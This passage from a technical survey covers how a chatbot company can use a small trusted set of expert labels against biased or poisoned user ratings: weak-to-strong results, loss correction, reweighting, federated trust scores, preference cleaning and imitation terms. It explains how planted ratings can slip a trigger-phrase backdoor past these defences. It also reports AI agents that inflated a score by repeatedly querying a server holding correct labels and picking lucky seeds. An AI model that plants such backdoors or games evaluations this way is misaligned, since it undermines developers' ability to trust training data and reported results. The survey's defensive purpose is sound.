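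The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor is 20. The results also cover human judges, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers, so they apply to the company's users. If users' verdicts on hard questions are less reliable than the chatbot's answers, their ratings can at most double the value of the experts' verdicts for measuring the chatbot's accuracy.

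### Cheap labels for a model that already knows a lot

The results so far concern measuring averages or training a classifier from scratch. A pretrained language model, by contrast, may already be able to tell good answers from bad ones and need only a few examples to show which distinction the trainers want. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than those labels. They used small language models as the supervisors.

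In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) varied how they split a budget between correct labels, priced at a notional $1 each, and weak labels, priced at $0.10 each. The weak labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The student, Llama-3 8B, trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard question-answering tests.

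With a budget of up to $64, buying only weak labels worked best. At $256 to $512, a mixture gave the highest accuracy, and from $1,024, buying only correct labels worked best. The table gives the best results at $0.10 per weak label, averaged over three tasks. The share of weak labels is the same with and without the examples in the prompt.

| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Weak share of labels |
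|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of labels, and a correct label costs ten times as much as a weak one, so they overstate how much of the money goes on weak labels. A full budget of $257 with 90% weak labels buys about 1,220 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so slightly more than half of the money goes on correct labels. At $1,025, the 30% that are weak cost only about $42. That is close to the all-correct strategy that worked best at $1,024 in the main experiment, which averaged over five tasks. Accuracy varies by two or three points between runs, so the exact boundary isn't meaningful.

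This resembles mixing two averages. Weak labels help at first because they are usually right, but after enough of them the student stops improving, and additional money is better spent on correct labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory for a regression model, where training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer even with unlimited data.

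The price of weak labels matters most when the budget is small. With $257 and no examples in the prompt, raising the price from $0.10 to $0.50 per label lowered accuracy from 77% to 63%. With $1,025, it lowered accuracy only from 82% to 80%. Choosing which examples get a correct label may also help. When Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the examples on which the student model's predictions were least certain after training on weak labels, accuracy at $257 rose from 77% to 79%, though that is within the variation between runs.

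More capable students needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, 1,024 correct examples didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 were enough to bring out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten, the smallest number OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, although its earlier training may have made the task unusually easy. This suggests that a few hundred trusted examples accomplish more with today's much stronger models, at least on questions whose answers the models already know. Mallen and Belrose didn't test whether a few hundred are enough for very high reliability, such as accuracy above 99%. The errors in their weak labels were also a small model's ordinary mistakes, and none were planted deliberately.

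### Newer experiments with weak supervisors

More recent work uses correct labels to decide which weak labels to trust. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. They trained the network on labelled questions from one test, applied it to unlabelled questions from other tests, and gave the student only the answers predicted most likely to be correct. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning.

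| Student and weak teacher | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Selected weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, taught by Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| OLMo2-13B, taught by OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The larger Qwen model gained almost as much from a random selection of weak labels as from correct ones, even though its teacher was right only about half the time. The OLMo model gained very little until Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected the labels. So weak labels alone can work very well or hardly at all, and a company without trusted examples would have trouble finding out which. The selection method also doesn't solve an overall shortage of trusted labels, because it needs many correct answers from a similar test. It worked less well when the new task had a different format, such as chess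 puzzles instead of multiple-choice questions.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses weak labels only for questions that a classifier predicts the strong model can't answer by itself. In its experiments, the weak and strong models were Qwen models with 1.8 billion and 14 billion parameters. With correct labels, the strong model was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the weak one, and using the weak labels selectively recovered more of that gap than using all of them.

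Preferences between chatbot responses are closer to the company's problem and have proved harder. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, measured the *performance gap recovered*, which is 0 if the student only matches its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion. Their best score was 0.23.

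They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a score. No student trained on those labels, but the agents used the scores to choose between methods, and sometimes to pick lucky random seeds. The 0.97 therefore reflects a great deal of trusted feedback as well as weak supervision. The best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and preference data, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

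## Using trusted examples to filter, reweight or correct the rest

The company could also use its 200 checked answers to decide whether to discard each of the million ratings, give it less weight, or correct for the chance that it is wrong. Most of the methods in this section date from 2022 or earlier, and researchers tested them mainly on image classifiers. Reward models and AI judges have largely replaced them for preference data, but the older methods show more clearly what the trusted examples contribute and how they can fail.

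### Rejecting data that lowers accuracy

The simplest filter either keeps or rejects a whole batch of untrusted ratings. Researchers working on spam filters called this *reject on negative impact*.

1. Train a model without the batch and measure its accuracy on the trusted set.
2. Add the batch, retrain the model and measure again.
3. Drop the batch if accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin.

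Later versions search for the group of examples whose removal gives the highest accuracy on the trusted set. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) described these as among the best methods of the time for finding mislabelled data.

Testing the ratings one at a time would take a million training runs, and a single rating would hardly ever change the result. Testing them in batches of 1,000 would take only 1,000 runs, but the company would then have to allow for noise. Suppose a harmless batch changes the model's verdict on 10 of the 200 trusted answers, and each change is equally likely to fix a mistake or create one. The net change has a standard deviation of about 3 answers, or 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. To avoid throwing out many harmless batches, the company might reject only those that reduce the number of correct verdicts by more than 6. An attacker could then spread planted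 ratings thinly enough for every batch to pass. If the planted ratings only install a backdoor, they may not reduce accuracy at all on trusted answers that don't contain the trigger.

After 1,000 such decisions, the 200 answers are also no longer an independent test of the final model, so the company would need to set aside other answers to test it.

### Gold loss correction

Throwing out wrong ratings wastes information if the errors follow a pattern. If every user always pressed the wrong button, the ratings would be as useful as perfect ones to anyone who knew this. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) introduced *gold loss correction*, which estimates the pattern from a small set of trusted examples with correct labels. It then uses these examples and a large set of doubtful labels to train a classifier that predicts the true class.

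1. Train a first classifier on the untrusted data to predict the labels as given, mistakes included.
2. Run it on the trusted examples of each true class and average the probabilities it gives. The averages fill a table C, in which C_ij estimates how often an example of class i gets label j.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the true class. On untrusted examples, multiply its probabilities by the table, which turns them into a prediction of the doubtful label, and compare that with the label. On trusted examples, compare its probabilities with the label directly.
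4. Discard the table and use the second classifier on its own.

Suppose users give the wrong rating 40% of the time, to good and bad answers alike. If the second classifier thinks an answer is 90% likely to be good, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is

0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.4 = 0.58

If 58% of similar answers have a thumbs-up, training doesn't change the classifier's 90% estimate. Without the table, the classifier would learn to predict 58%. With equal error rates, the correction doesn't change which answers rank highest, but it can change decisions when the rates differ. If good answers get 90% thumbs-up and bad ones 60%, an answer with 65% thumbs-up has only a 17% chance of being good.

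The company has to estimate these rates. If it counts the wrong ratings among 20 trusted answers per class, its estimate of each 40% rate has a standard error of √(0.4 · 0.6/20), or about 0.11. The correction depends on the gap between the thumbs-up rates of good and bad answers. The true gap is 0.2, and the estimate of it has a standard error of about 0.15. In 13% of samples, the estimated gap is zero or negative. At zero the ratings seem to contain no information, and below zero the second classifier learns to treat a thumbs-up as a sign of a bad answer. With 100 trusted answers per class, the estimated gap is zero or negative less than 1% of the time.

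Averaging probabilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, is usually less noisy than counting. If the first classifier correctly gave every good answer a 40% chance of a thumbs-down, one trusted example of a good answer would be enough to learn that rate. The estimate then depends on how accurate the probabilities are. Using only the classifier's top choice for each answer would be a mistake, because a good classifier would almost always choose the more common rating and the estimated error rate would be close to zero instead of 40%.

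Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on standard image collections, with 5% of the images (2,500) as the trusted set. The table gives the error rate averaged over eleven levels of corruption, from 0% to 100%.

| Classes and type of corruption | Trusted images only | All images, no correction | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, random wrong labels | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.0% |
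| 10 classes, each class mistaken for one other | 39.6% | 53.3% | 6.6% |
| 100 classes, random wrong labels | 82.4% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| 100 classes, each class mistaken for one other | 82.4% | 62.1% | 27.1% |

Consistent mistakes do the most harm if left uncorrected, but the least after correction, because the wrong labels still contain information about the right ones. Even when every cat has the label "dog", that label can be used to identify the cats, which is impossible with fully random labels.

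The gains were smaller when the labels came from a weak classifier, a setup closer to AI feedback. On the ten-class images, the classifier's labels were right only 40% of the time. Correction lowered the error only from 28.3% to 26.9% with 500 trusted images, but from 25.9% to 19.2% with 5,000.

Correction with a very small trusted set can increase error. On photographs of house numbers with random wrong labels, correction with 1% trusted images raised the average error from 25.5% to 28.1%, while 5% lowered it to 2.8%. The likely reason is that the 1% set had too few examples of each digit, but 0.1% did slightly better than 1%, so unstable training may also have contributed.

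For the chatbot company, the main weakness is that the table has only one error rate per class. Suppose half of the bad answers are flattering and get 70% thumbs-up, while the other half get 10%. The table records only the average for bad answers, 40%. If good answers get 60%, the second classifier will classify the flattering answers as good, because they get thumbs-up even more often than good answers usually do. Training directly on the trusted examples offsets this a little, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the table.

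### Weighting examples by their gradients

A method that Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) described in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* makes no assumption about the pattern of errors. It uses the *gradient*, the list of numbers that shows how the loss on an example would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also reduces the loss on the other. At each training step, the method compares every untrusted example i in the current batch with the average gradient of the trusted examples:

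weight_i = max(0, g_i · g_trusted) / (sum of the same quantity over the batch)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The model then takes its training step using these weights and calculates new ones for the next batch. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the trusted gradient is (2, 1). Untrusted examples with gradients (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0) have dot products with the trusted gradient of 3, 1 and −2. Their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the third has no influence on this step.

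Ren and colleagues tested reweighting on the ten-class images. With 40% of labels changed at random and 1,000 trusted images, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 86.9%. Training on the trusted images alone gave 46.6%. But random weights, which use no trusted images, reached 86.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from making it harder for the network to memorize wrong labels. The trusted images mattered more when 40% of labels were all changed to a single "background" class. With ten trusted images per class, reweighting then reached 86.7% and random weights 69.5%. Ordinary training, stopped early and then continued on the trusted images, reached 85.2%.

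In a similar test, cutting the trusted set used for reweighting to as few as 15 images lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, and using more than 100 brought no further improvement. Continuing ordinary training on the trusted images took about 1,000 of them to match reweighting's accuracy.

Reweighting can remove the influence of a wrong label but can't recover the information in it. Hendrycks and colleagues compared reweighting with gold loss correction over the full range of corruption levels. On the ten-class images, the average error was 27.3% for reweighting and 6.9% for gold loss correction. On the 100-class images with random errors, reweighting did worse than no correction.

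An attacker can also plant examples whose gradients agree with the trusted gradient. Suppose one parameter affects all answers and another affects only answers containing a secret phrase. No trusted answer contains the phrase, so the trusted gradient is (1, 0). A planted rating with a gradient of (0.5, 3) gets a positive weight because its dot product with the trusted gradient is 0.5. The resulting update changes the secret-phrase parameter six times as much as the shared one.

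Such a rating can even be accurate, because the attacker could give a thumbs-up to good answers that contain the phrase. The experts would agree with these ratings, but the reward model might learn to reward the phrase itself and later give high scores to harmful answers that contain it. With images, this is known as a clean-label backdoor, and Zeng and colleagues cite one that worked when only 0.05% of the training data was poisoned. Ren and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, their method never increases the loss on the trusted set, but this doesn't protect against an attack that can succeed without increasing that loss.

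### Weighting whole sources

Judging a source is easier than judging a single rating, since a source provides many examples to compare with the trusted set. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measured how far each source departs from a trusted reference set by its *discrepancy*:

d_i = the largest value, over all classifiers h being considered, of | error of h on source i − error of h on the reference set |

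For yes-or-no labels, they estimated this by flipping the labels in one of the two datasets and training a classifier on both together. If it fits the combined data well, some classifier can be right about the source and wrong about the reference set, so the two disagree. The method then chooses weights w_i that add up to 1 and minimize

Σ w_i · d_i + λ · √( Σ w_i² / m_i )

where m_i is the number of examples from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours using a lot of data. The learner picks λ by testing different values on the reference set.

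Suppose there are three groups of 500 ratings, two with a discrepancy of 0.1 and one with 0.5. At λ = 1, the third group gets no weight, and it gets some only when λ is above about 13. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to the reference set, so if the reference set is itself one of the sources, the method trains on trusted data alone.

One experiment used each of 957 Amazon products in turn as the target, with 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. Source weighting had an average error of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for all the reviews pooled, a fairly small gain from 95,600 extra reviews. The method was more useful for protecting against corrupted data. Konstantinov and Lampert divided animal photographs into a trusted group of 500 and 59 untrusted groups of the same size, then corrupted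 some of the groups in six ways. With 50 groups corrupted, source weighting was clearly better than pooling in 468 of 510 comparisons, clearly better than the trusted photographs alone in 442, and never clearly worse than either. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as the trusted photographs alone.

The company can't use this on individual users because most of them have rated only a few answers. It could group them by country or account age, but the method would then miss an attacker whose accounts were spread across the groups.

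### Trust scores in federated learning

In *federated learning*, phones or organizations train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes, called updates, to a central server that combines them. The server never sees the data, and a participant can send any update it likes. An earlier defence had used a trusted set to reject suspicious updates, but as Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) explain in *FLTrust*, it often didn't work. Their own method combines the idea of weighting sources with the idea of comparing gradients. The server trains on about 100 trusted examples to produce its own update, g_0, and gives each participant a trust score based on the angle between the two updates:

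trust_i = max( 0, cos(g_i, g_0) )

It then rescales every update to the same length as g_0 and averages them, weighted by trust. Without the rescaling, one participant could dominate the average by sending a very large update.

When 20 of 100 participants were malicious and used an attack designed to beat FLTrust, its error on handwritten digits was 6%, compared with 5% without an attack. Training on the server's 100 images alone gave an error of 21%. On the ten-class photographs, FLTrust's error rose from 18% to 20% under attack, while the error of plain averaging rose from 16% to 90%, no better than guessing. FLTrust withstood such attacks with 40% to 60% of participants malicious, depending on the dataset. It also kept the success rate of a backdoor attack at or below 3%, but that attack relied on sending greatly enlarged updates, which the rescaling undoes. The planted rating in the earlier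 example, with a gradient of (0.5, 3), would still get a trust score of 0.16.

The 100 examples also have to be reasonably representative. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of them from a single class, with these results:

| Share of trusted images from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, designed attack | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
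| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A moderately skewed trusted set was good enough until there was an attack, so a company that tested its trusted set on ordinary data could easily miss the weakness. At 80% skew, the photograph model failed even without an attack, because honest updates that taught it about the other classes no longer pointed in the same direction as the server's update.

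### When the trusted set is contaminated

All of these methods assume the trusted examples are correct. Zeng and colleagues tested five defences with a few bad examples in the trusted set.

| What the defence does | Bad examples in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | finds 99.95% | finds 3% |
| Recognizes backdoored networks | 10 of 1,000 | scores 99.9% (guessing scores 50%) | scores 63% |
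| Removes a backdoor (I-BAU) | 8 of 1,000 | backdoor works 13% of the time | 82% |
| Removes a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | 30 of 1,000 | backdoor works 19% of the time | 63% |
| Reweights mislabelled images (MW-Net) | 20 of 100 | 91% accuracy | 82% accuracy |

The reweighting method, which is related to the one by Ren and colleagues, was by far the most tolerant of errors in its trusted data. It still beat the 70% accuracy of ordinary training when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out when a method averages over the trusted set. A poisoned image does more harm because it trains the defence to accept what it should detect. Even with an uncontaminated trusted set, a detector can make mistakes if the clean data later shifts.

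Human checking doesn't reliably keep poisoned examples out. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional data labellers to inspect sets of 1,000 small images, 10% of them poisoned. The labellers caught about 92% of the images with wrong labels and 89% of those with both a trigger and a wrong label. When the label was right and the image was only subtly altered, they missed more than 86%. They also rejected 9% of the clean images, so in that case about 9.5% of the images they approved would still have been poisoned. Even when they caught 89%, about 1.3% of the approved images would have been poisoned, which is more than it took to defeat I-BAU.

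Meta-Sift looks for a clean subset of the data when no examples are trusted at the start. It relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data should predict poisoned data badly.

1. Train a model together with a small network that gives each example a weight. The small network learns to split the data so that a model trained on the high-weight part has a large loss on the rest.
2. Repeat this with different random seeds.
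3. Score randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of every image with each of the resulting networks, and average the scores.
4. Keep the highest-scoring images in each class.

In all twelve attacks on the ten-class image dataset, the 1,000 images selected by the method contained no poison. Two attempts to design an attack against the method also failed. However, it could reliably extract only about 5% of a dataset, enough to support a defence but not to train a good model. It also relies on poisoned examples being a minority. If 60% of raters prefer flattery, it might well select the ratings that favour flattery as the clean ones.

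### Cleaning preference data

For language models, the usual approach is now to use other models to judge the labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, a benchmark released in September 2025, Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, none of which uses a small trusted set. They trained Llama3-8B on four public datasets with *direct preference optimization*, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and scored the results with a reward model they had not used for cleaning. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

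| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs where GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs where most of six reward models disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the label where most of six reward models disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest score on every dataset. Reversing their labels instead was worse each time, and on three datasets it was worse than leaving the data unchanged. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the vote had marked unreliable, they found many with vague or empty prompts, such as a greeting. Neither response to such a prompt is worth learning from, so reversing the label doesn't help. The advantage of voting mostly held for other models and training algorithms, but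 with one algorithm, removal lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31.

These scores can't show whether the removed labels were wrong, because the datasets have no verified answers. Yeh and Li suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels for this reason. The reward model that gave the scores may also share preferences with the six that cleaned the data. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user on a substantial share of prompts. If most of the six had this bias, they would vote to remove ratings that favour correcting the user, and a seventh model with the same bias would score the result as an improvement.

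Skywork-Reward-V2 and CleanRM start from verified examples, but they depend on those examples covering the kinds of answer that the raters misjudge.

The chatbot company has too few checked answers to train a good filter, but its experts could audit one by checking 100 random ratings that the filter removed and 100 that it kept. If 70 of the removed ratings turned out to be wrong, the company could estimate the filter's precision at 70%, give or take about 9 percentage points with 95% confidence. The experts could also see whether the 30 correct ratings had something in common, such as being a thumbs-up for an answer that told the user they were mistaken.

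## Adding imitation of trusted demonstrations to the training objective

The chatbot company can also use its experts' rewritten answers as *demonstrations*, which are responses for the model to copy. It can keep training on users' ratings and add a term that penalizes the model for giving the demonstrations a low probability:

loss(π) = feedback loss(π) + λ · average of −ln π(y | x) over the trusted demonstrations

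Here y is the trusted response to prompt x, and λ is the weight of the imitation term. A trusted response contributes 0.69 to the average if the model gives it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gives it 1%.

The feedback loss and the imitation loss have different gradients. Suppose the feedback loss is the negative of the average reward, and the model computes probabilities from an adjustable score for each response. A training step on the feedback loss raises the scores of responses with above-average reward and lowers the others, each in proportion to its current probability. A step on the imitation loss raises the trusted response's score, most strongly when its probability is low, and lowers every other response's score in proportion to that other response's probability.

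Suppose a prompt has one trusted response and one flattering response, and a faulty reward model scores the flattering one higher by Δ. With a weight of λ on imitation, the combined loss is lowest when the probability of flattery is 1 − λ/Δ, or zero if λ is at least Δ. When 60% of raters prefer flattery, Δ is 0.41, as in the earlier example. Setting λ to 0.5 then removes the flattery, while setting it to 0.2 leaves the probability at 51%. If planted ratings raised Δ to 5, the model would flatter 90% of the time even with λ at 0.5. The company doesn't know how large the score gaps are, and a very large λ would outweigh the useful feedback as well.

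### Adding bad behaviour costs little

The trusted policy is the distribution of answers the experts would write. With many demonstrations, the imitation term approaches D(trusted ‖ model) plus a constant that reflects how varied the experts' answers are. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026) gives the same identity for supervised fine-tuning, and warns that this training can't directly reward successful behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations. Such training also hardly penalizes harmful behaviour that the demonstrations don't contain.

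Suppose the trusted policy takes some harmful action with probability 10^−12, and the trained model takes it 1% of the time but is otherwise unchanged. Then

D(trusted ‖ model) ≈ ln(1/0.99) = 0.010 nats

D(model ‖ trusted) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/10^−12) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 = 0.230 − 0.010 = 0.220 nats

The experts almost never take the harmful action, so an average over their responses reflects only that everything else has become 1% less likely. The table gives both divergences for this change and a few others.

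| Action's probability under the trusted policy | Under the model | D(trusted ‖ model) | D(model ‖ trusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−12 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 10^−100 | 1% | 0.01 | 2.25 |
| 10^−12 | 50% | 0.69 | 13.1 |
| 1% | 10^−12 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

A model that did something disastrous in one answer out of a hundred would score almost perfectly on the imitation loss, however unlikely the experts were to do the same. The usual KL penalty on distance from a reference policy measures the divergence in the other direction, and would be 22 times as large in the first case if the trusted policy were the reference.

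The imitation term is much better at preventing forgetting, as in the last row. It grows without limit as the probability of a trusted response approaches zero, so a model that stopped correcting users would incur a very large loss. But this protection applies only to prompts that resemble the demonstrations. A backdoor whose trigger appears in no demonstration doesn't change the imitation loss.

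### Where an imitation term comes from in theory

Engineers were adding imitation terms to preference training before there was a good theory of why the terms helped. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derived such a term from the problem of choosing a policy when the data leaves the reward uncertain.

The paper's example has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The only data is one comparison, in which a rater preferred a to b. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so any policy that sometimes gives a and never gives b minimizes it. One such policy gives a half the time and c, the worst response, the other half. If −ln π(a) is added to the loss, only the policy that always gives a minimizes it.

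In general, they look for the policy π that does best against the least favourable reward model r that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. The policy maximizes, and the reward model minimizes,

η · [ average r of π's responses − average r of baseline responses − τ · D(π ‖ π_ref) ] + misfit(r)

The misfit is the reward model's average Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. The baseline responses come from a fixed policy and are needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. With a larger η, the reward model can fit the data less closely to give the policy's responses lower rewards. This max-min problem reduces to a simple loss.

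1. Swap the order, so that the reward model comes first and the policy responds to it. This gives the same answer under certain conditions, for example if the set of reward models is compact and convex.
2. As before, the best policy for a fixed r is π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z is the rescaling factor. Its average reward minus the KL penalty is τ ln Z.
3. Rearrange this to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(y) = τ ln( π_r(y) / π_ref(y) ) + τ ln Z.
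4. Substitute both results into the objective. In the square brackets, Z cancels and leaves −τ ln π_r(baseline response), plus a constant. In the misfit, only differences in reward matter, so Z cancels again and leaves the DPO loss.

The final objective is

loss(π) = DPO loss(π) + ητ · average of −ln π(baseline response)

The imitation term changes the direction of training, but a stronger KL penalty does not. A DPO step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. As training continues, both can lose probability to responses that were not in any comparison, as long as the rejected one loses more. Changing the KL penalty's strength, τ, only rescales the step on each comparison, whereas the imitation term always raises the probability of the baseline response.

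The guarantee depends on a coverage condition. For every reward model under consideration, take its average error on the difference between a good target policy's responses and the baseline's, and divide by its typical error on the comparisons in the dataset. The largest such ratio, C, must be finite. Up to logarithmic and other factors, the trained policy then falls short of the target by at most

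(1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) / √n

where n is the number of comparisons and R is the range of possible rewards. A smaller term depends on the target's KL divergence from the reference policy. The data only has to cover the target, not every bad response that the model might give. But if C is large, doubling it requires about 16 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The bound is also loose, since the factor (1 + e^R)² is 14 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5.

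Liu and colleagues added the imitation term to DPO for two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, using η = 0.005. The preferred responses kept a notably higher probability during training than under plain DPO. The improvement in quality was small. GPT-4 preferred the version trained with the imitation term to the plain DPO version in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. Each test used only 150 prompts, so the 95% margin of error is about 8 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

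### Imitating the experts instead of the raters' favourites

In these experiments, the baseline responses were the ones raters preferred in the same comparisons used for the DPO loss. The proof assumes that the raters' choices follow the true reward, apart from the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model. It therefore covers errors from having too little data, but not errors from biased or planted labels. If the one comparison in the three-response example had the wrong label, the same loss would teach the model always to give b. Similarly, if the chatbot company trained its model to imitate the answers that users liked, the model would learn to imitate flattery.

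The derivation allows other baselines, so the company could use its experts' demonstrations as the baseline. This would give the model some examples that don't share the users' bias, but the guarantee wouldn't necessarily hold, because users never rated the experts' rewritten answers and the data may not cover them. The company could fix that by asking users to compare some of these answers with the chatbot's own, but the guarantee would still concern the reward implied by the users' choices, and that reward may favour flattery.

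A small set is also easy to memorize. If every training step used as many demonstrations as ratings, the model would see each of the 200 demonstrations 5,000 times in one pass through the million ratings. The model could learn to reproduce them almost word for word. The imitation gradient would then nearly vanish, and the ratings could keep changing the model's answers to other prompts. To detect this, the company would need to hold out some demonstrations and check whether the model's loss on them was rising.

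### Demonstrations in the reward model

Demonstrations also contain information about rewards, because a good reward model should score an expert's answer highly. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, use them to train the reward model and the policy together. The reward model must fit the comparisons, and the policy that is best for that reward model must give the demonstrations a high probability. Training alternates between two steps:

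1. Improve the policy against the current reward model, with a KL penalty.
2. Update the reward model on the comparisons, while also raising its scores for the demonstrations and lowering its scores for the policy's own responses.

The second step penalizes responses that the policy currently gives but the experts wouldn't. However, a harmful response that makes up only 1% of the policy's samples is rarely penalized, so the training signal against it is as weak as with plain imitation. If the policy learns directly from the data instead of through a reward model, the method reduces to DPO plus an imitation loss.

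*Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (ICLR 2025) reports an experiment in which a model with 1 billion parameters learned from 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. The model's average score from a public reward model was 1.17 with joint learning, 0.75 with DPO plus imitation, 0.71 with the standard sequence of training stages and 0.46 with DPO alone. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the differences on six standard benchmarks were smaller, with averages of 64.8% for joint learning, 64.3% for DPO plus imitation and 63.2% for DPO. Neither experiment resembles the company's position, because the smaller model's demonstrations were preferred responses from a preference dataset, and the larger model had 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons.

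With a small trusted set, joint learning can be worse than training in stages. Li and colleagues work out the solution for a choice between two responses when every demonstration and every comparison counts equally. The probability of a response is then the share of all demonstrations and comparisons that favour it. If 180 of the company's 200 demonstrations correct the user and 20 agree with the user, while 60% of a million comparisons favour agreeing, the probability of agreeing is still about 60%.

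- Joint learning gives (20 + 600,000) / 1,000,200, so the model agrees 60% of the time and the demonstrations have almost no effect.
- Training in stages multiplies the odds from the two sources, which gives (0.1/0.9) · (0.6/0.4) = 0.17, so the model agrees 14% of the time.
- Joint learning with each demonstration counted 5,000 times gives 35%.

Li and colleagues regard the first result as an advantage because they assume that both datasets faithfully reflect the same preferences, so the larger one is more accurate. This reasoning fails if the larger dataset is biased, as with the pooled averages earlier.

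### How much trial and error demonstrations save

Demonstrations have a clearer theoretical benefit when the reward is sound but learning from it is slow. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a learner that has N demonstrations from an expert and can then practise. Each attempt lasts H steps, and at each step the learner is in one of S states and chooses one of A actions. The method trains a copy of the expert with the imitation loss, then uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from the copy. To get within ε of the best possible average reward, it needs on the order of

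H⁶S³A² / (Nε²)

attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Twice as many demonstrations therefore halve the practice needed.

The copy's error, measured as D(expert ‖ copy), is of order SAH/N. The KL penalty adds at most τ times that error to the learner's shortfall, so a better copy allows a stronger penalty, with τ of order Nε/(SAH). A stronger penalty reduces the number of attempts needed, which is about H⁵S²A/(τε). Substituting for τ gives the rate above.

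The result assumes that the expert's average reward is at most ε/2 below the best possible. If the company's experts fall 0.1 short, the theorem doesn't cover targets closer than 0.2 to that best. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees true rewards. A version for human feedback has the same rate if there are enough demonstrations and comparisons, but the comparisons must follow the true reward. So the demonstrations reduce how much practice the learner needs, but the theorem doesn't show that they protect against a wrong reward.

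### When the demonstrations are wrong too

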